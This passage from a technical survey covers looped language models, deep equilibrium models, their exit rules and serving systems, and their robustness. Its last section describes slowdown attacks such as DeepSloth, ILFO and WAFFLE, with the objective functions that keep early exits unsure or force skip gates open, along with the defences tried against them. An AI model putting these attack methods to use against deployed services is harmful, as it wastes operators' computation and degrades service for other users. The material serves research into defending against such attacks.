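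The second way makes one decision per token before looping starts. The router scores each possible loop count *j* and picks the best:

$$\text{loops}=\arg\max_j\ g_j(h)$$

This needs no future tokens, but the router may send too many tokens to the same depth unless training balances them.

The first scheme fixes how many tokens each loop handles, so it also fixes the size of the KV cache. If each loop stores entries only for the tokens that reach it, a three-loop model needs two-thirds of an ordinary model's cache, and attention in the last loop compares one-ninth as many pairs of tokens. If every loop instead reuses the first loop's entries, the cache shrinks to a third of an ordinary model's, but each loop still has to read entries for the whole text.

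Bae and colleagues tested base model sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At equal training compute, their models predicted text better than ordinary and fixed-loop models, scored higher on standard tests, and had higher throughput.

### When tokens in a batch stop at different loops

As with early exit, a batch has to keep going until its deepest token stops. Wu and colleagues counted the loops at each stage:

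| Model and threshold | Maximum | Predicted average | Run by average token | Run by a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370M, averaged states, 90% | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 370M, every loop scored, 30% | 8 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Ouro 2.6B, 50% | 4 | 3.4 | 3.55 | 3.96 |

Ouro's saving therefore falls from about 10% to 1%. The second model ran 1.6 times as fast as it did with eight loops, but would have run 2.3 times as fast with a fixed number of loops equal to its average.

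Unlike ordinary early-exit models, looped models can process tokens at different depths in the same batch, because every loop uses the same weights. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) presents the first complete serving system built on this idea. Whenever a token exits, another takes its slot before the next loop. One recorded batch for Ouro 1.4B held 29 tokens on their first loop, one on its second and 34 on their fourth.

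The processor would sit idle after each loop if it had to wait for the software to determine which tokens were exiting. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore trained a gate that signals each exit one loop in advance. It matched the original gate's accuracy, but every token must go through at least two loops. A gate that set the total number of loops before the first one, like the second kind of router in Mixture-of-Recursions, performed poorly.

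With refilling, Ouro generated text 1.32 to 1.53 times as fast as with four loops for every token, which was 96% to 99% of the speedup its exits made possible. Huginn's speedup was 1.30 to 1.37 times, and it did best when the batch shrank without being refilled, because half of its stored layers lie outside the loop and running them for a few new tokens at a time takes too long. These tests replayed recorded exits, so they measured only speed. In a separate test on school mathematics, Ouro did well down to an average of about 2.5 loops and Huginn down to about eight.

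Variable depth also complicates reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate a lot of text. The fast software for doing this is built for models in which every token takes the same path. Zhu and colleagues tried generating text with all four loops and then treating some tokens as if they had exited earlier, but this didn't improve Ouro.

### Gaps in the cache

Leaving a loop early also creates gaps in the KV cache. Geiping and colleagues let later tokens use the deepest entry available. In Huginn this works without extra training, probably because the same matrices produce the keys and values in every loop.

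When Wu and colleagues left the gaps empty, their gated models did worse than a model without a gate running the same number of loops. Copying each token's last entries into the gaps restored almost all of the gated models' lead.

A simpler cache keeps one entry per token and layer, and each loop overwrites it. With this cache, Huginn's score on school mathematics rose slightly, from 30.9% to 32.5%, but Ouro's fell from 78.1% to 0.2%. Zhu and colleagues had reported almost no loss for Ouro. They shared entries across loops only while writing the answer and kept separate ones for the prompt, which may explain part of the difference. But even when entries were also shared during the prompt, they reported a loss of just over ten points, much smaller than the drop to 0.2%. The near-zero score agrees with the result in *Looped Latent Attention* for a model of the same shape.

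### Fewer loops for reading than for writing

*Not All Loops Cost the Same* presents LoopDuet, a serving system that sets separate loop counts for reading the prompt and writing the answer. In one question-answering test, prompts averaged 796 tokens and answers fewer than five, so reading accounted for more than 99% of the layer applications. LoopDuet runs the last token of the prompt at the full writing depth because that token produces the first word of the answer.

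With 16 loops for reading and 32 for writing, Huginn handled 1.87 times as many requests as with 32 for both, and lost 0.09 points of accuracy. Much of that gain doesn't require separate counts. Using 20 loops for both was almost as accurate, and LoopDuet, which sets the counts separately, was only 1.19 times as fast. Extra writing loops sometimes didn't help, and 12 for reading with 24 for writing did slightly worse than 12 for both. For a looped version of the open model OLMo, four loops for both was the fastest setting that kept accuracy close to its full-depth level.

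LoopDuet can also lower the reading depth when the server is busy. If *q* is how long the oldest request has waited for its first word, in seconds, OLMo's reading depth *P* is

$$P=\mathrm{round}(4-2z),\qquad z=\frac{q-0.25}{0.75}\ \text{ limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

The model runs three loops when the wait is 0.6 seconds and two when it is a second or more. Adjusting the depth this way kept accuracy 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than using the best fixed reading depth that met the same one-second target. The model may read a long prompt at several depths as traffic changes.

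### Learned exits against a fixed loop count

An exit rule is worth having only if it beats running fewer loops for every token. On the MMLU test, Ouro 1.4B scored 60.4% with two fixed loops and 66.7% with three. Answering half the questions at each depth would average 2.5 loops and score 63.6%, while the model's exit gate scored 66% at the same average. The gate scored about 64% before the second training stage, so nearly all of its advantage came from that stage. Schwethelm and colleagues also found that adaptive exits beat fixed loop counts on school mathematics at every average depth, for both Ouro and Huginn.

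Ouro's gate is good at choosing which tokens get more loops. Wu and colleagues found that, for tokens that ran more than one loop, the last loop reduced the loss by 1.1 to 1.7 (in natural-log units), while the next one would have reduced it by less than 0.05. With an average of 2.4 loops, the gate beat a fixed loop count by 0.30 bits per byte. In batches of 32 without refilling, that advantage fell to 0.012. These comparisons overstate the gate's advantage, because Ouro does badly when every token stops early, and a model trained for two or three loops would probably do better.

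Wu and colleagues made that fairer comparison with their own models. Their best gated models, running about three loops, beat a model without a gate by 0.02 bits per byte. To see how much of this came from choosing the right tokens, they shuffled the loop counts among the tokens of the smallest model, which worsened its score by 0.008 bits per byte. Much of the remaining advantage disappeared when they retrained the model without a gate on shallower depths. The gated models had no advantage beyond noise over a model that always ran three loops in training.

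There was little room for improvement, since going from three loops to eight lowered the loss of these small models by only about 0.02 bits per byte. However, the gated model was much more flexible about the number of loops. When Wu and colleagues ran the smallest models with two loops instead of three, the gated model's loss rose from 1.23 to 1.25 bits per byte, while the loss of the model trained only for three loops rose from 1.22 to 1.69.

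## Deep equilibrium models: iterating to a fixed point

If a network applies the same block often enough, it may reach a state that the block no longer changes. A deep equilibrium model takes this state, the fixed point, as its output. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that networks with shared weights tended to approach such a state as they got deeper, and proposed solving for it directly. With *f* for the block and *x* for the input, the output is the state *z*\* for which

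$$z^*=f(z^*,x)$$

The model has no fixed number of layers. A solver searches for a *z* that the block leaves almost unchanged, and stops when the difference between *z* and the block's output falls below a tolerance or the search reaches a step limit. The amount of computation therefore depends on the input, up to that limit.

The simplest search is to keep applying the block, as a looped transformer does. Bai and colleagues instead rewrote the equation as *g*(*z*) = *f*(*z*, *x*) − *z* = 0 and used a root-finding method. Newton's method, the best known, uses the slope of *g* to estimate where it reaches zero. For a state with thousands of numbers, the slopes form an enormous matrix that takes too long to invert. Broyden's method builds up an approximate inverse *B* from the changes it has seen between earlier steps, and updates the state by

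$$z_{k+1}=z_k-\alpha B_k\,g(z_k)$$

where *α* sets the step size.

### A fixed point with one number

Take a "layer" that acts on a single number, *f*(*z*) = *az* + 1, and start from *z* = 0. After *n* steps of plain iteration,

$$z_n=\frac{1-a^n}{1-a},\qquad z^*=\frac{1}{1-a}$$

so the remaining error is a fraction *a<sup>n</sup>* of the fixed point. With *a* = 0.5, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and 7 steps come within 1%. With *a* = 0.9, the fixed point is 10 and the same accuracy takes 44 steps. With *a* = 0.99, it takes 459. At *a* = 1 every step adds 1 and the sequence never settles.

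With *a* = 2, the fixed point is −1, but plain iteration goes to 1, 3 and 7, moving further away each time. Newton's method reaches −1 in one step because *g* is a straight line. An equilibrium model can therefore have a usable fixed point that looping would never reach.

In a real layer, the Jacobian *J* takes the place of *a*. This matrix describes how each number in the layer's output responds to a small change in each number of the incoming state. Its spectral radius, *ρ*(*J*), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Near the fixed point, each pass multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error by roughly *ρ*(*J*). If the spectral radius is just below 1, the layer is still stable, but solving for its fixed point takes many steps.

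### Training without storing the steps

Huginn's developers saved memory by training through only the last eight passes. Implicit differentiation makes it unnecessary to store any of them. When the weights *θ* change slightly, the fixed point moves, but the new one must still satisfy the equation. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta}=J\,\frac{dz^*}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}
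\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{dz^*}{d\theta}=(I-J)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}$$

and, for a loss *L*,

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}\,(I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}$$

Every term on the right-hand side depends only on the fixed point, the input and the weights. The software can therefore discard the intermediate steps, so this part of training uses the same amount of memory whether reaching the fixed point took 5 steps or 500.

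In the one-number example, differentiating *z*\* = *az*\* + 1 gives d*z*\*/d*a* = *z*\*/(1 − *a*). This derivative is 4 when *a* = 0.5 and 100 when *a* = 0.9, so the fixed point also becomes much more sensitive to *a* as the layer approaches instability.

Nobody actually inverts *I* − *J*. The software solves for a row vector *u* that satisfies

$$u=u\,J+\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}$$

and multiplies it by ∂*f*/∂*θ*. This is another fixed-point problem, though a linear and usually easier one. A common shortcut replaces the inverse with the identity matrix, which keeps only the first term of *I* + *J* + *J*<sup>2</sup> + … . In the example with *a* = 0.5, the shortcut gives a gradient of 2 instead of 4, with the right sign but the wrong size.

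All of this assumes that the solver has reached the fixed point. If it stops well short, the formula doesn't give the gradient of the output the network computed.

### The 2019 language models

Bai and colleagues built equilibrium versions of a transformer and of TrellisNet, a convolutional network with shared weights. The table shows results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The memory figures are for training and exclude word embeddings.

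| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrellisNet, 70 layers | 180 million | 29.2 | 24.7 GB |
| Equilibrium TrellisNet | 180 million | 29.0 | 3.3 GB |
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 110 million | 23.6 | 9.0 GB |
| Equilibrium transformer | 110 million | 23.2 | 3.7 GB |

The equilibrium models matched ordinary ones of their size with far less memory. Checkpointing, which discards intermediate states and recomputes them when needed, achieved part of this saving by reducing TrellisNet's memory use to 5.2 GB. A larger Transformer-XL, with 257 million parameters, had a much better perplexity of 18.7.

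The equilibrium transformer also took 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.8 times as long to run.

### Keeping the layer away from instability

Deep equilibrium models get slower as training goes on. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, report that a model can need more than three times as many solver steps at the end of training as at the start. They suggest that training tends to produce what is in effect a deeper network, which moves the layer towards instability. A step limit keeps the running time down, but the solver then stops further from the fixed point and the gradients become noisy. Small design changes can also make training fail. When they moved the normalisation inside the transformer layer, training diverged after about 25,000 steps.

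Their remedy adds a penalty for a large Jacobian. Computing the spectral radius during training would take too long, so they penalise the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral radius. Even that doesn't require writing out the matrix, because for a vector *ε* of independent standard normal numbers

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\varepsilon^{\top}J\rVert^2=\lVert J\rVert_F^2$$

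A single random vector per example is enough in practice. With *d* for the length of the state and *γ* for the strength of the penalty, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert\varepsilon^{\top}J\rVert^2}{d}$$

On WikiText-103, the penalty cut the solver from 30 steps to 12 and roughly halved training time, while perplexity rose from 24.0 to 24.9. Stopping the original model after 12 steps gave a perplexity of 29.2. The penalty also allowed the version with the moved normalisation to train successfully. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the penalty cut a small image model from 27 steps to 14 and lowered its accuracy by about one point.

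The penalty only reduces the drift towards instability, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, and a strong penalty makes the model less accurate. Some tasks also need many steps, because if each application of a layer lets a pixel draw on only a small neighbourhood, six applications can't carry information across a large photograph.

A stricter approach is to build the layer so that it always has exactly one fixed point. Winston and Kolter did this in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020). Their layer is *f*(*z*, *x*) = ReLU(*Wz* + *Ux* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and they write the matrix *W* as

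$$W=(1-m)I-A^{\top}A+B-B^{\top},\qquad m>0$$

*A* and *B* can take any values during training without breaking the guarantee. When the layer's state is a single number, the *B* terms cancel, leaving *W* = 1 − *m* − *A*<sup>2</sup>, which is always below 1. A graph of the layer's output then rises more slowly than the line where output equals input, so the two cross exactly once.

*W* can still be a large negative number, in which case plain iteration may fail. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) describes this problem as common. For example, the only solution of *z* = ReLU(1 − 5*z*) is 1/6, but plain iteration starting from 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the new one at each step gives 0.1, 0.14, 0.156 and so on towards 1/6. The operator-splitting methods used for these networks also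 take smaller steps. According to *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026), they converge linearly when *m* is positive, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) gives a similar guarantee by showing that, under its conditions, the fixed point minimizes a bowl-shaped function. Bai and colleagues object that such designs restrict the layer too much to scale well. Guaranteed convergence can still be slow, and monotone networks also need more steps as training proceeds.

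### When extra steps help

A model might solve harder problems if it runs for longer than it did in training. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) argue that this depends on path independence, which means that the model reaches the same final state from any starting state. The one-number layer is path independent when *a* = 0.5, since every starting value leads to 2. When *a* = 1, the result is the starting value plus the number of steps, so running for longer just gives a different answer.

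One test of path independence computes a solution for each of two inputs in the usual way, then recomputes each one starting from the other input's solution. The score is the average cosine similarity between the first and second solutions for the same input.

In one test, networks trained on 32-bit strings had to determine, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd. In another, networks were trained on 9 × 9 mazes and tested on larger ones. On the harder problems, path-independent networks kept improving as they ran more steps, while the others got worse once they exceeded the number used in training. This correlation could have some other cause, so Anil and colleagues also changed the training. Starting from random states or running a random number of steps raised both the path-independence score and accuracy on harder problems, while penalising path independence lowered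 both.

The claim applies only to networks that have already learned the training task, because more steps don't help a network that always converges to a wrong answer. Path independence also requires re-injecting the input at every step, as Huginn does. If the input only set the starting state, a network that reaches the same final state from every start would give the same output for every input.

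### Resistance to adversarial examples

When a fixed point attracts nearby states, the solver can still return to it after someone slightly alters the state partway through. This does not protect against adversarial examples, because they alter the input, which moves the fixed point itself. For example, adding 0.01 to the constant in *f*(*z*) = *az* + 1 moves the fixed point by 0.02 when *a* = 0.5 and by 0.1 when *a* = 0.9.

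In tests, equilibrium models without special training were as vulnerable to attack as other networks. Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, seemed to help a lot, but some of the apparent gain came from weak attacks. The standard attack changes each pixel slightly to make the model's answer worse, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If the gradient is wrong, the attack fails and the model looks robust.

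Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found an extreme case on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one model with only eight solver steps, too few to get near a fixed point. It classified 78% of unaltered images correctly and 80% of attacked ones, so the attack was clearly failing. An attack using a gradient calculated through a few actual solver steps reduced accuracy to 37%. Another, which used only the model's responses to trial images and no gradients, reduced it to 6%.

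Reaching the fixed point didn't remove the problem entirely. Yang and colleagues tested a possible defence in a model with 50 solver steps, taking the answer from an early intermediate state. Accuracy was 75% under the standard attack, which uses the gradient from the final state, but 12% when they targeted the intermediate states.

They then compared their best-defended equilibrium models with ordinary networks of the same size, all trained adversarially. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks.

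| Model | Unaltered images | Gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Equilibrium model, same size | 79.7% | 47.1% | 48.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| Equilibrium model, same size | 81.2% | 51.7% | 54.1% |

Yang and colleagues call the two types of model competitive. Judged by the worse of the two attacks, the equilibrium models are about one point behind, and they also lose three to five points on unaltered images. These results show no special advantage from the fixed point.

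A certified method proves that no input change below a certain size can alter the answer, so its guarantee does not depend on any particular attack. Earlier certificates for equilibrium models either tracked ranges of possible values through the network or bounded how fast its output could change as the input changed. These bounds tend to be too loose for large images and work only for particular designs, such as monotone networks.

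Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, use randomised smoothing instead, which works with any classifier. The software adds random noise of standard deviation *σ* to 10,000 copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If *p* is a cautious estimate of that answer's share, no change to the image shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

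can alter the result, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius *R* is 0.64. The certificate is statistical, with a 0.1% chance of error in these experiments.

Solving 10,000 fixed-point problems took 12.9 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 88 seconds for a larger ImageNet one. Gao and colleagues therefore start each search from the previous copy's solution, which is usually close. This means the answers are no longer independent, so the researchers check a sample with the full solver and reduce the vote to account for the errors they find. On CIFAR-10, three steps per copy took 2.6 seconds and worked nearly as well as 30. With either number of steps, the model was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 45% of images, compared with 41% for an ordinary 110-layer network. At a radius of 1, the figure was 23%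 for all three.

These percentages aren't comparable with those for the attacks. The radius measures the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. The attacks could change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which gives a length of 1.74, more than the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 tests.

### Do looped language models settle?

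A looped model runs a set number of passes, or stops by an exit rule, whether or not its state has settled, but the models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) solve for a fixed point. An ordinary transformer makes a first prediction, and a further block refines it until it stops changing. Training uses the identity-matrix shortcut. Other looped models may still come close to a fixed point, even though they aren't designed to.

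In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 loops on school mathematics problems and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one. A looped version of Llama, a Parcae model and Huginn settled quickly, but the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro kept drifting.

Layers in a looped block can keep changing the state after the block has settled. If a block of four layers returns its input unchanged, the state after the first layer can still differ from the state after the second. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the model repeats the same cycle of states on every loop. Attention patterns settle too, because each layer receives nearly the same state every time.

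The three models that settled all receive the prompt again on every loop, while Ouro receives it only once. To separate this from the effects of training, Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with random weights. None was stable without re-injection, but most were stable with it. The exceptions included models with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation. One of the unstable models looked settled by cosine similarity because its state vector had grown so long that each update hardly changed its direction. An exit rule based on cosine similarity could therefore treat an unstable state as settled.

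They also trained small Parcae-style models, changing only the matrix that carries the old state into the next loop. They replaced it with a single number *ρ*, which has the same role as *a* in the one-number example. Training used about eight loops on average and never more than 16. With *ρ* = 0.25, the state and the quality of predictions stayed steady far beyond 16 loops. With *ρ* = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. This is good evidence that stability itself matters, though only from models of about 140 million parameters.

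*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, October 2026) compares eight models. It separates "re-read" loops, which receive the prompt on every pass, from "carry" loops, which hold it only in their state. The paper counts a token as settled if its state moves less than a quarter as far per loop at the end as at the beginning.

| Model | Type of loop | Loops run | Tokens that settled |
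|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Re-read | 16 | 98–99% |
| Looped OLMo | Re-read | 16 | 100% |
| Parcae 1.3B | Re-read | 8 | 100% |
| LoopUS 1.7B | Carry | 20 | 100% |
| Ouro 2.6B | Carry | 6 | 93–96% |
| Ouro 2.6B, reasoning version | Carry | 6 | 86–92% |
| Ouro 1.4B, reasoning version | Carry | 6 | 40–62% |
| Ouro 1.4B | Carry | 6 | 10–19% |

A model can therefore settle without re-reading the prompt. LoopUS has a gate that smooths its updates, but the larger Ouro settles without one. This test is much weaker than running 128 loops, because it uses six loops and compares only the last change with the first. Changes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 would pass, but a state that kept changing in this way, always in the same direction, would never reach a fixed point.

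The predicted token usually settles before the state does. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had reached their final value after one loop. In Huginn, only 33% had done so after one loop, and it took eight to eleven loops to reach 90%. In all the models, harder mathematics problems made almost no difference to how many tokens settled, so settling is a poor guide to difficulty.

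The effect of extra loops fits the path-independence argument fairly well. Huginn was trained with random starting states and random loop counts, two of the changes that helped in Anil and colleagues' experiments. Its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt rose from 45% to 62% over 16 loops, with nearly all of the gain coming by the tenth and no later decline. Ouro 1.4B, which was trained with exactly four loops, fell from 60.5% to 58.0% by the sixth. The re-read models also tolerated very large random changes to their starting state, but the carry models did not.

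A loop that re-reads its input and has settled is therefore close to an equilibrium model with a very simple solver. Running it longer usually does little harm but also little good, because further loops do no new reasoning once the state stops changing. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps a model reason or limits its reasoning.

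## Attacks on running time: slowdowns, planted triggers and timing leaks

An early-exit network saves time only if one of its early exits gives a confident prediction, and an equilibrium model saves time only if its state converges. Both conditions depend on the input, so anyone who supplies the input can try to keep the network running longer. Researchers first showed this with image classifiers.

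### Keeping every exit unsure

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked early-exit classifiers with a method called DeepSloth. These networks stop when an exit's top probability is high enough or its entropy is low enough. With ten classes, the least certain prediction possible gives each class 10%, which no sensible threshold accepts. DeepSloth looks for a small change *v* to the image *x* that brings the prediction *p<sub>i</sub>* of every intermediate exit close to this uniform distribution *u*:

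$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\mathrm{CE}\big(p_i(x+v),\,u\big)\qquad\text{with every } |v_j|\le 0.03$$

*K* is the number of exits, including the final one, and CE is cross-entropy. The limit of 0.03 keeps the change too small for people to notice. In the main tests, the attacker knows the network's weights and calculates a separate change for each image.

To compare networks with different numbers of exits, Hong and colleagues plot the share of images that have exited against the share of the full computation used so far. They call the area under this curve the network's efficacy. It is close to 1 if most images exit almost at once, and 0 if none exits early. If the curve rises in steps, the area is

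$$E = 1-\frac{\text{average depth}}{\text{full depth}}$$

so the 24-layer early-exit example, with its average of 12.4 layers, has an efficacy of 0.48. (Hong and colleagues estimate the area slightly differently, so the formula matches their scores only roughly.) The table shows two of their networks on CIFAR-10.

| | VGG-16 efficacy | VGG-16 accuracy | MobileNet efficacy | MobileNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
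| No attack | 0.77 | 89% | 0.83 | 87% |
| Misclassification attack on all exits | 0.85 | 10% | 0.93 | 3% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% | 0.01 | 12% |

The misclassification attack made both networks faster because it pushes the exits towards a wrong label, and a confidently wrong exit still stops the computation. Testing a network only for wrong answers can therefore miss its vulnerability to slowdowns.

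DeepSloth also ruined accuracy in these tests, which an operator would soon notice. But when Hong and colleagues designed the attack to produce predictions tilted slightly towards the correct label, VGG-16 kept 81% accuracy with an efficacy of only 0.02.

The delay matters most when a network is split between a small device and a server. The device runs the layers up to the first exit and sends an image to the server only if the confidence at that exit is too low. A round trip to the server takes about 11 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, the device normally sent 5% of images, for an average delay of 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96%, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds. On a harder set of images, where the device already sent 67%, the average rose only from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds. The paper's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times is the victim's added delay divided by the roughly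 2 milliseconds the attacker spent on each image.

If we count arithmetic instead of delay, the attack usually takes more work from the attacker than from the victim. Calculating the change to an image takes several forward and backward passes through the network, while the victim has to run only one full pass. A single change that worked on every image would solve this problem, but the best one Hong and colleagues found was much weaker than changes calculated for each image. It lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.62, and that of MSDNet, the network with features at several scales, only from 0.89 to 0.85.

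An attacker who doesn't have the victim's weights can train a similar network and use it to build the images. Images built on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63, but those built on VGG-16 barely slowed MSDNet.

### Opening the gates of a layer-skipping network

A layer-skipping network has no exits to confuse. Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020), in *ILFO*, instead targeted the internal values that determine which layers run. In a typical design, gate *i* produces a number *G<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, and its layer runs if the number reaches a threshold *τ*. Pan, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *GradMDM*, write the aim of the attack, for an altered image *x′*, as

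$$\min_{x'}\ \gamma\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2-\sum_i \min\big(G_i(x'),\,\tau\big)$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original, and *γ* sets how strictly. The second rewards higher values at closed gates and excludes gates that are already open.

Haque and colleagues report that ILFO could undo up to 100% of the computational savings of such networks. For SkipNet, a widely studied layer-skipping classifier, *GradAuto* reports that more than 84% of the savings were undone on CIFAR-10.

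The rest is hard to recover because the attacker has to divide a limited change among the gates. For example, two closed gates might be at 0.42 and 0.20, with a threshold of 0.5, and the attacker might be able to raise their total by only 0.10 before the change becomes visible. Raising both equally gives 0.47 and 0.25, so neither layer runs, while raising only the higher gate gives 0.52, so one layer runs. Opening one gate can also close another, which is a real difficulty in a network like SkipNet with 32 gates. Pan and colleagues concentrated on the gates nearest the threshold and avoided changes that would close open ones. This forced more computation than ILFO did, with less visible changes.

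Gates seem to be partly vulnerable to the same attacks as early exits. Hong and colleagues tested SkipNet on DeepSloth images they had built to attack MSDNet, without adapting them to SkipNet's gates. The share of computation SkipNet saved fell from about 50% to 32%, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 37%.

### Slowing a text classifier

Words can't be changed slightly, as pixels can, so attacks on text replace whole words. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) adapts two existing text attacks to create WAFFLE, which swaps words for near-synonyms and favours those that bring the exits' predictions closer to uniform.

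They tested 12-layer versions of the language models BERT and ALBERT with three exit rules. DeeBERT stops when entropy is low, PABEE stops when several layers in a row agree, and PastFuture combines the predictions of earlier exits with estimates of what later exits will predict. The figures below are for the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Exit rule | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Share lost |
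|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | 0.35 | 0.09 | 74% |
| PABEE | 0.32 | 0.08 | 75% |
| PastFuture | 0.50 | 0.15 | 70% |

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex exit rules are more vulnerable. PastFuture lost the most efficacy in absolute terms, but it also started with the most, and all three rules lost about the same share of their starting efficacy on this task. The comparison also doesn't isolate the exit rule, because DeeBERT ran on BERT while the other two ran on ALBERT. On another task, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PastFuture's efficacy fell from 0.50 to 0.05.

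Text attacks meant only to cause errors barely slowed DeeBERT. One cut its accuracy at spotting duplicate questions from 92% to 67% but raised its efficacy from 0.36 to 0.40. PastFuture was the exception, losing about half its efficacy on some tasks to such attacks.

Many of the altered texts are visibly ungrammatical. In one, "I'll work on it if I can" became "I'll task on it if me can", which moved the exit from layer 7 to layer 12. In a sample of 100 effective texts, 84 had a verb that didn't agree with its subject. The share of words changed didn't affect the slowdown. Coalson and colleagues suspect that ungrammatical text is unlike anything in the training data, so no exit classifies it with high confidence.

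The attack was roughly half as strong against a separately trained copy of the same model. Texts built using BERT had almost no effect on ALBERT with the same exit rule. An attacker with no model to practise on could add the same word to every input, but this had little effect. The most effective of 1,000 random words lowered efficacy by 9%, or by 18% when repeated three times.

### Defences that fail, and some that help

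Adversarial training, the usual defence against altered inputs, preserves some of the computational saving under attack but reduces the saving on normal inputs. Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 on images from a standard misclassification attack. This raised its efficacy under DeepSloth from 0.01 to 0.33, but lowered its efficacy on normal images from 0.77 to 0.61 and its accuracy from 89% to 72%.

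Training on DeepSloth images instead gave an efficacy of 0.74 on normal images and 0.44 under attack. By the formula above, the attack could still roughly double the computation. This network also had little protection against ordinary attacks. An ordinary attack on all its exits reduced its accuracy to 14%, compared with 35% for the network trained against that attack.

The text classifiers did worse. After adversarial training, PABEE had an efficacy of about 0.04 on normal text, so there was almost no saving in computation left for an attack to remove. Coalson and colleagues then lowered its patience from six layers to two. One model began to exit early, but its accuracy was only 53% on a task with two possible answers.

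Cleaning the text with ChatGPT before running the model worked better. Coalson and colleagues had ChatGPT correct 50 altered texts from each of two tasks. The average exit moved from layer 11.5 to 7.5 on one task and from 9.6 to 7.1 on the other, and accuracy rose by 12 and 24 percentage points, respectively. The grammar checker Grammarly made almost no difference.

Cleaning inputs with ChatGPT makes little sense as a practical defence, because a call to ChatGPT takes far more computation than the upper layers of BERT, which has only 110 million parameters. A cleaning step reduces total computation only if it uses less than the early exits save.

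Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs bypass the exits unusually often. The server already has this information, so the check requires almost no extra computation. However, an attacker could evade it by spreading requests over many accounts, and it could also flag honest users who send difficult inputs.

### How bad can a slowdown get?

No input can make a network run more layers than it is allowed to run. If normal inputs use an average depth of *d* and the maximum is *D*, the worst possible slowdown is

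$$S_{\max}=\frac{D}{d}=\frac{1}{1-E}$$

For the 24-layer example, this is 24/12.4, or 1.9 times. An efficacy of 0.77 allows a slowdown of about 4.3 times. An attack can therefore slow the networks with the biggest savings the most, but even they end up only about as slow as an ordinary network. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes the same kind of limit for hardware that saves energy by skipping zeros, where an attack can't force more work than the hardware does when it skips nothing.

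Gu and colleagues point out that a dynamic network under attack can be somewhat slower than an ordinary network, because exits and routers also take computation. FlexiDepth ran slower than its base model even on normal text.

The bound is per request. If a share *q* of requests is hostile, the server's total computation rises by a factor of at most

$$1+q\,(S_{\max}-1)$$

which is 1.09 when a tenth of the requests attack the 24-layer network. This formula assumes that requests run separately. In a batch that waits for its deepest token, one hostile request holds up all the others. With eight requests in a batch, however, the average step in the example already runs 21.7 of the 24 layers, so there is only about a tenth left to lose. Serving systems such as DREX recover more of the saving, and so leave an attacker more to take away.

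The same calculation covers the other designs in earlier sections:

| Design | Normal use | Maximum | Worst slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early exit, 24 layers | 12.4 layers | 24 layers | 1.9× |
| Mixture-of-depths, top-*k*, 12.5% capacity | 1.125 layers per pair | 1.125 layers per pair | 1.0× |
| Mixture-of-depths, threshold without a limit | 1.125 layers per pair | 2 layers per pair | 1.8× |
| Ouro 1.4B with its exit gate | 2.5 loops | 4 loops | 1.6× |
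| Huginn, averaging 8 loops with a cap of 32 | 36 layer applications | 132 layer applications | 3.7× |
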